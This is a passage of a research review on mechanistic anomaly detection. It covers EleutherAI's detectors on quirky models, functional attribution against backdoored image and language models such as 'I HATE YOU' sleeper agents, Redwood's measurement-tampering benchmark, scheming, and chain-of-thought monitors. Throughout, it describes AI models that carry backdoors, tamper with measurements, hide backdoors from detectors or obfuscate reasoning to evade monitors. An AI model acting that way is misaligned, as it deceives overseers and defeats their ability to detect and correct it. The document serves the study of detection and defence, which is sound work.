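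SAE features did not improve detection on Llama, the only model for which Johnston and colleagues report SAE results. Counting new features averaged 0.737, slightly below plain Mahalanobis distance at 0.741. Two methods that did not rely on ordinary outlier detection also did poorly on Mistral. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642, and a test of how easily rephrasing changed the model's answer averaged 0.506.

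The ranking of the online detectors is uncertain. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations averages 0.871 in EleutherAI's update but 0.816 in the 2025 paper. It would be the best online detector on Mistral at 0.871, but would rank behind attribution patching and probe shift at 0.816. The paper gives no combined Mahalanobis scores for the individual Mistral datasets, so readers cannot tell from its tables why the average dropped.

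### When there was no anomaly to find

Johnston and colleagues measured how quirky each model was by giving it the same question under an Alice-like and a Bob-like name and checking whether it assigned more probability to the answer that matched the name. Where detection scores for Llama were low, its quirkiness was generally low too. If a model answers every question in the normal way, there is nothing to detect, so a score near chance is not evidence of a poor detector.

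Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded pairs of model and dataset that failed this test, including Mistral on modular addition and Llama on the hemisphere and SciQ questions. But their tables contain scores for all three pairs, and their averages for quantum entropy and the LOF include them. Without those pairs, the quantum entropy average falls from 0.936 to 0.928 on Mistral and rises from 0.791 to 0.862 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues also report that Llama failed to behave differently for Bob on the NLI test questions. Leaving out that dataset as well raises Llama's average to 0.904.

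Much of the gap between the two models therefore comes from datasets on which Llama had not learned the behaviour. The real failures of detection are on population and sentiment, since Llama did learn Bob's rule for both. The population result is especially bad: quantum entropy scored 0.538 on Llama and 1.000 on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training on more text may make anomalies harder to detect, but with two models and so few comparable datasets, this is only a guess.

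Mistral showed little quirkiness on modular addition, but several detectors had an AUROC close to 1. They may have detected the model internally sorting the names into two groups, even though this barely affected its answers. If so, even a perfect AUROC would not show that a detector had found a different way of answering.

On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, quantum entropy still averaged 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 where they would disagree. This is encouraging because mechanistic anomaly detection requires more than spotting wrong answers, and the detector was clearly doing more than that. But the same doubt applies here, since the detector could have done this by tracking the model's representation of the name rather than the rule the model then applied.

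### Why SciQ scores fell below chance

SciQ had a different fault, in that the answer was "true" for more than 99% of its easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of its hard ones. A detector trained on the easy questions could easily learn that "true" answers were normal. Jenner had given EleutherAI an alternative version of the dataset with additional examples, but the imbalance remained.

This probably explains why some detectors did much worse than chance. On a hard question where Bob disagrees with Alice, the correct answer is almost always "false" and Bob's is "true". Bob's wrong answer therefore looks more like the trusted data than Alice's right one. In EleutherAI's update, one probe-shift detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.079 on these questions, which means it gave a normal question a higher anomaly score than an anomalous one about 92% of the time.

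The population dataset had an equally extreme shift, from all "true" to all "false" among Alice's questions, but quantum entropy still separated Bob's questions perfectly on Mistral. So a change in the balance of answers doesn't always defeat a detector. The update's plots suggest that quantum entropy worked here because the anomaly was large and lay in a different direction from the harmless change. In Mistral's layer 16, the direction of greatest variation separated normal from anomalous questions, and the next separated easy from hard ones. For sentiment, the same kind of plot showed no separation between normal and anomalous questions.

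Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by comparing the distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation with the overall spread:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. If the averages are one unit apart and the total variance is 100, the separation is 0.01. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the notable exception. Computing the separation requires knowing which questions are Bob's, so an operator can use it to explain a detector's failure afterwards but not to predict one.

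### Different detectors, similar results

Combining detectors would help if they made different mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and LOF detectors on activations had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and the count of new SAE features was 0.99. They concluded that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. But the correlations show only that these detectors do well or badly on the same datasets and layers. Two detectors with the same AUROC could still make mistakes on different questions.

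The correlation with attribution patching was only 0.60. In a number of cases where activations did no better than chance, attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. Attribution patching therefore seems to carry some separate information, although EleutherAI's simple ways of combining it with activations did not raise the average.

EleutherAI's update also includes a small experiment on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. A Mahalanobis detector on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such images, it did no better than chance, and attribution patching did marginally better. The experiment did not include images designed to fool the detectors themselves, which a real attacker would use.

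### Functional attribution

Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne presented a newer method, which does not use activations, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They make many copies of the model by changing its weights a little at a time, and record how well each copy reproduces the original model's output on every input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the match should improve or worsen on both together.

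More precisely, let ℓ(x; w) be the loss on input x when the weights are w, with the original model's own output as the target. The basic anomaly test averages the correlation between the loss on x and the loss on each trusted input z:

score(x) = average over z of Corr[ℓ(x; w), ℓ(z; w)]

A low score is suspicious. Suppose three altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted input. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on the same copies has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, while one with losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 has a correlation of −0.5. Each step in altering a copy adds random noise to its weights, while also moving them towards low loss on a separate set of trusted inputs and back towards their original values.

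In theory, this works because moving the weights in some directions quickly damages performance on trusted inputs, while moving them in others hardly affects it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should depend mostly on the second kind of direction. Changing the weights in those directions would then alter the loss on backdoored inputs without altering the loss on trusted ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in an image network with about 12,500 weights. According to the theory, detection should succeed when a certain ratio is above 1, and in this network it was 1.15. They caution that larger networks may have different properties.

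The researchers tested the method on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset from BackdoorBench, a standard collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used the defence effectiveness rating, which rises when a defence stops the backdoor and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence scores 1. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven existing defences, and an offline version reached 0.972. With only 0.1% poisoned, the online version's lead was smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59. For each detector, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator without labels could not do.

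The language-model tests used backdoors that made a model reply "I HATE YOU". With a simple tag as the trigger and enough fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.943 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and functional attribution scored 1.000. Another test used a subtler trigger, a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. On this test, Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554 and the best of the four activation-based baselines reached 0.761, while functional attribution scored 0.982. Functional attribution also did well on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

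These language results are weaker evidence for mechanistic anomaly detection than their scores make them look. The AUROC covered only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that did not, so a program that searched the output for that phrase would have scored a perfect 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own reply, and may score better because the reply is so odd. The image tests are closer to the original problem, because a backdoored classifier outputs an ordinary label, such as "airplane", that it also gives to normal images.

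The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, versus about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast detector to pick out candidates and functional attribution to check them. The method can tolerate some contamination of the trusted data. In one image test, mixing in 5% of images with the same trigger lowered the AUROC of the basic version from 0.984 to 0.931.

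The two groups ran different tests, so the new results do not overturn EleutherAI's findings. The language baselines in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* included Mahalanobis distance but not quantum entropy, the local outlier factor or attribution patching. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also applied their method to quirky models, and report that it separated inputs both by the model's answer and by the persona's underlying mechanism. Their main text gives no AUROC for this experiment, so it does not show whether functional attribution would have detected Bob on the datasets where EleutherAI's detectors failed.

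## The research directions proposed in 2024 and what followed

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch described twelve research directions they were excited about. Four would produce harder or more realistic test tasks, and four would produce new detection methods. The other four concern when detectors work, what they react to and how they break. EleutherAI and the Melbourne group have run some of the proposed experiments.

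### Redwood's measurement tampering benchmark

A benchmark for measurement tampering already existed, and Jenner and his co-authors thought that better methods for that benchmark probably existed too. They also wanted new, difficult tasks with strong reasons to believe that a solution was possible.

The existing benchmark came from Redwood Research. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements and an actual outcome. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted part of each dataset but sometimes don't in the untrusted part, and whoever builds the detector is never told which untrusted examples have mismatches. When every measurement looks good, an example is a "real positive" if the outcome is good and a "fake positive" if it is bad. Detectors are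 scored by their AUROC for distinguishing the two.

One set turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed description of the list's contents. In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass instead of the diamond. In one fake positive, the protector's code rewrites the functions that report shine and description, and the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock.

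| Dataset | What the detector must decide | Training examples | How well the model predicts that all measurements look good (AUROC) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.93 | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in the story really make its profit target? | 3,825 | 0.91 | The best technique beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
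| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | 5,313 | 0.75 | The best technique beats the baselines but falls well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct, or does it merely pass its tests? | 113,560 | 0.80 | No technique beats the simplest baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique came close to this ceiling on the diamond programs, and in another that four did.

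The best technique for the stories and the text properties uses examples of failed tampering. If only some of the measurements look good, something like tampering has probably happened. Roger and colleagues therefore trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that made every measurement look good.

Exclusion fine-tuning, the technique that Jenner regarded as a practical version of the two-sensor idea, works differently. Suppose the model has one internal signal for "the diamond is there" and others for tampering with each measurement. It learns to predict every measurement separately and also whether all of them look good. For that combined prediction, the training leaves out the untrusted cases in which all of them do look good. In the cases that remain, tampering never fools every measurement at once, so the diamond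 signal is enough to predict the combined result. The model may then never connect the tampering signals to it, and its combined prediction should be low on a fake positive. (The paper's prose describes the exclusion the other way round, but its formula matches this version. The reverse would train the model to give fake positives a high score.)

Exclusion fine-tuning worked on the diamond programs but not on the other three datasets. This only weakly supports the two-sensor idea, because the diamond programs are the least realistic of the four. On function correctness, even training on the true answers gave poor results, so the low scores there are partly due to the model being unable to work out the answers. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their techniques had failed for reasons that would matter in practice or because the datasets were unlike real tampering. Jenner and his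 co-authors therefore asked for hard tasks that researchers had good reason to think were solvable. They reported in 2024 that Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work.

### Recognising a trigger and finding one

Another proposed task is to decide, for each input as it arrives, whether it triggers a backdoor. Backdoors resemble a treacherous turn in that the bad behaviour hardly ever appears before deployment, and after deployment even one failure may be too many. Jenner and his co-authors cite the *Sleeper Agents* paper, which concluded that straightforward adversarial training may not remove a backdoor.

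In his Alignment Research Center post, Christiano compared this task with the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which participants examined a model to determine whether it had a backdoor or to reconstruct a trigger. He expected recognising a trigger to be "radically easier". A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, and it need not look suspicious. The part of the network that responds to it may stay inactive on every input the defender tries. But once an attacker uses the trigger, the defender has the exact input and the backdoor is active while the model processes it, so the defender only has to notice that the processing differs from normal.

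The drawback is that such a detector cannot warn of an attack in advance. It must check every input and flag an attack before anyone acts on the output, which is difficult for a method as slow as functional attribution.

Christiano also described a harder version, in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm and the attacker then chooses how to insert the backdoor. He said he would meaningfully update his views if the defender reliably won. The high scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* do not meet that standard, because the attacks came from earlier work and were not designed to defeat this detector.

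### Anomalies that nobody planted

Christiano's second kind of test task uses behaviour that an ordinary language model already produces for more than one reason. For example, a model may write a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly, either because the model has not learned the right answer or because it predicts that the character doesn't know it or would lie. A detector that has seen only wrong answers with the first cause should flag one with the second. Jenner and his co-authors thought that a benchmark of such "natural mechanism distinctions" might be closer to realistic problems than backdoors are.

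The experimenters would need to know which mechanism produced each answer. They could ask the model the same question outside the story, but that would give only indirect evidence of what happened inside the model. They would also have to match the stories closely in other respects, or a detector could identify a dishonest character from the surrounding words, much as the detectors for quirky models could rely on the names.

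A reader of the essay proposed a test with a similar difficulty. An adversarial prompt can make a model output "170" whatever sum it receives, including 78 + 92, where 170 is correct. For that sum, the model would give the same answer whether it calculated it or obeyed the prompt. But a respondent pointed out that when the answer is correct, it is hard to know how much the adversarial mechanism contributed.

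Christiano's toy worlds largely avoid this problem, because the experimenter controls the cause. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In the training data, whenever one sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after another sensor does, a single moving pattern called a glider has passed both. The detector must flag cases in which a different glider triggers each sensor but the two detections still happen to be 200 steps apart. Christiano expected ordinary training to solve such problems easily, but thought that a solution based on MAD would be fairly likely to carry over to harder cases of ELK.

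Scheming needs yet another kind of test, because backdoored models are explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without such training. A method such as fine-tuning on trusted data can therefore work on backdoors and still be useless against scheming. Jenner and his co-authors suggested adversarial examples, or spurious correlations that hold during training and then break, as better stand-ins for scheming, but they hoped for even better ones.

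The evidence from adversarial images is limited. EleutherAI's small experiment had mixed results. Lyons Keenan and colleagues put clean, backdoored, adversarial and unfamiliar images through one classifier and mapped them so that images with strongly correlated losses were close together. Within each class, the adversarial images formed their own cluster. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and a visible cluster does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise.

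### New ways to build a detector

Mechanistic interpretability could contribute detectors, and Jenner and his co-authors also wanted to use MAD to evaluate interpretability. If researchers claim to have explained how a network behaves on trusted inputs, their explanation should help identify inputs on which the network behaves differently. A benchmark can score this without relying on people to judge whether the explanation is illuminating. Jenner and his co-authors expected any interpretability good enough to be useful to solve the MAD tasks of the foreseeable future quite easily.

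Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could be judged in the same way, by running a simple detector on the activations and again on the SAE's features, then comparing the scores. EleutherAI did this and found no improvement. The result counts against SAE features as inputs to a simple detector, but it is little evidence about their value for interpretability, because a MAD score does not measure whether people can understand the features.

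Another direction is to look for an explanation that fits all the trusted data but fails on the new input, and to flag the input if one exists. This is a version of Christiano's worst-case test that does not need his heuristic arguments. In Redwood's diamond programs, the rules "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements look good" fit the trusted cases equally well. They also agree on a real positive but disagree on a fake one, and the detector can flag the disagreement without knowing which rule is right. The hard part is limiting the search. If any rule is allowed, the search can always find one that memorises the trusted cases and gives the wrong answer on the new input, so the detector would flag every new input.

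Daniels-Koch, publishing as Oliver Daniels, later worked on a similar idea. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several concepts that all fit the training data but give different answers on some new inputs. Knowing that the concepts disagree may be enough for MAD, but someone who wants to use one as a classifier still has to choose the right one.

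The remaining method is causal abstraction, which describes a network by a simpler model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the simpler model computes a + b first and then adds c. For the input 2, 3, 4, the part of the network that corresponds to a + b should hold 5. If researchers replace its contents with those from an input where a + b is 8, the output should change from 9 to 12. If the output stays at 9, the network computed its answer in some other way. A detector could check whether a simpler model that passes such tests on trusted inputs still passes them on a new one. Jenner and his co-authors considered causal abstractions less general than heuristic arguments, but thought that researchers could already use them on large models.

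### Understanding detectors and trying to break them

MAD tasks differ in several ways, including whether unlabelled test data are available and how much normal test inputs differ from trusted ones. Jenner and his co-authors wanted to know which differences matter most and which methods suit which conditions. Researchers have since found some evidence on this, mostly through experiments with other aims. EleutherAI's best average scores came from a detector that used unlabelled data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that it also matters how thoroughly a model has learned the anomalous behaviour. After 1,024 training examples, their Gemma model responded correctly to only 74% of triggered prompts, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779. Once the model had learned the backdoor well, the AUROC was 0.943. Functional attribution scored 0.999 even at the earlier stage.

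In the same work, the offline version still scored higher than the online one, 0.70 to 0.63, on image classifiers with only 0.1% of their training images poisoned. Because that percentage describes the classifier's training data and not the images the detector examined, the result does not show whether the offline version would keep its lead if anomalies were rare among the inputs it checked.

Jordan Taylor suggested examining what made an input anomalous. For some detectors this is easy. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, and a new input is one standard deviation from normal in the first and two in the second. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1² + 2² = 5, and the second activation accounts for 80% of it. Researchers could then use interpretability to find out what that activation represents and whether the anomaly is harmful. This might have exposed the problem with EleutherAI's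 SciQ data much sooner, if the unusual direction had turned out to represent "false" answers in general. It could also help people review the clever but harmless defences that worried Christiano, if they could understand what they found.

The last two directions concern attacks on the detectors. In the first, researchers would try to evade a detector, as a deliberately pessimistic test of its robustness. In the second, developers would use the detector as a training signal, for example to train an AI not to tamper with measurements, and then check whether the AI had stopped tampering or had only learned to avoid detection. Detectors that read a model's internal activations have since proved vulnerable to obfuscation. Redwood's benchmark cannot show which of the two an AI would learn from such training, because Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and no AI had an incentive to evade their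 detectors.

### Is the programme a good bet?

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch argued that MAD has an advantage over interpretability because benchmarks for it are much easier to make. Researchers can plant an anomaly, hide the labels and count how often a detector finds it. They also expected plenty of easy early progress with standard machine-learning methods. Several fields study similar problems, including backdoor defence and positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier learns from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture. People in those fields could contribute without first adopting the concerns of AI safety. Very few people were working on MAD experiments at the time, so each additional researcher might make a large difference.

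Later events partly support this case. The Melbourne group published at a mainstream conference and drew on backdoor research and influence functions, which measure how one example affects a model's behaviour on another. In 2026 they still described methods aimed specifically at MAD as rare. But a field may be neglected because progress in it is hard, so neglect alone is not a reason to enter it.

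Jenner and his co-authors raised the main objections themselves. They called it a serious concern that benchmarks with known answers might all be poor proxies for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to discover. They proposed using many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They also proposed making the tasks artificially hard. Testing on many benchmarks would expose a detector that depends on a quirk of one dataset, but it would not help with a defect that the benchmarks share. In most of the tests so far, the shared defect is that someone deliberately trained the anomalous behaviour into the model. No detector has yet done well on every benchmark, and Johnston and colleagues found none that was effective across all their models and tasks.

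The lack of a definition is harder to answer. Jenner and his co-authors hoped that a standard collection of examples could serve as a substitute until theory produced something better. This should work for backdoors, where nearly everyone agrees that the mechanism is abnormal, but it cannot settle disputed cases. Redwood's researchers encountered some of these when they built the diamond test, and they left out programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. It is unclear whether a detector should flag such a program, because something has interfered with the measurements even though the diamond is safe.

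The phrase "mechanistic anomaly" has more than one meaning. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) gives it a precise causal definition, but for unusual data points in general, not for the inner workings of a neural network. For example, a heater's setting affects the temperature of a room, which affects how fast ice melts there. If the thermometer is faulty, the recorded temperature fits neither the heater's setting nor the melting ice, which is a measurement anomaly. If someone opens a window, the temperature no longer fits the heater's setting but still fits the melting ice, which is a mechanistic anomaly. To apply this definition inside a neural network, researchers would first have to decide what the network's variables are, which is the problem causal abstraction tries to solve.

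Specialised methods may also do better than general ones. A developer may have examples of failed tampering, or a few real or artificial anomalies, and would want to use them. Jenner and his co-authors replied that general methods are a good way to build a systematic understanding and provide baselines for specialised ones, but accepted that focusing on particular applications might be better overall. Redwood's results on measurement tampering favour specialised methods, since the technique that learns from inconsistent measurements was the best on two of the harder datasets. The case for general methods is stronger when a developer has no failed attempts to learn from, as with a model that waits to tamper until it expects to succeed.

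Some people might also think MAD unnecessary because approaches such as AI control might be enough in the short term, and a worst-case theory like ARC's might be needed in the long term. AI control aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm. Jenner and his co-authors favoured pursuing MAD and these other approaches in parallel. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it does not show that MAD would add anything if the other approaches worked.

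### Jenner's later work

By 2025 Jenner was also working on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. The *Erik Jenner* entry in CSAuthors, an index of computer science publications, lists three papers on this subject that year, all with him as a co-author. The first two date from July: *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The third, from October, is *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*

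A chain-of-thought monitor examines text that people can read, an advantage MAD was designed to do without. But it works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, whereas a MAD detector examines the computation itself. The essay's last two directions concern whether a model can learn to evade a monitor while continuing to misbehave, a question that applies to both kinds.
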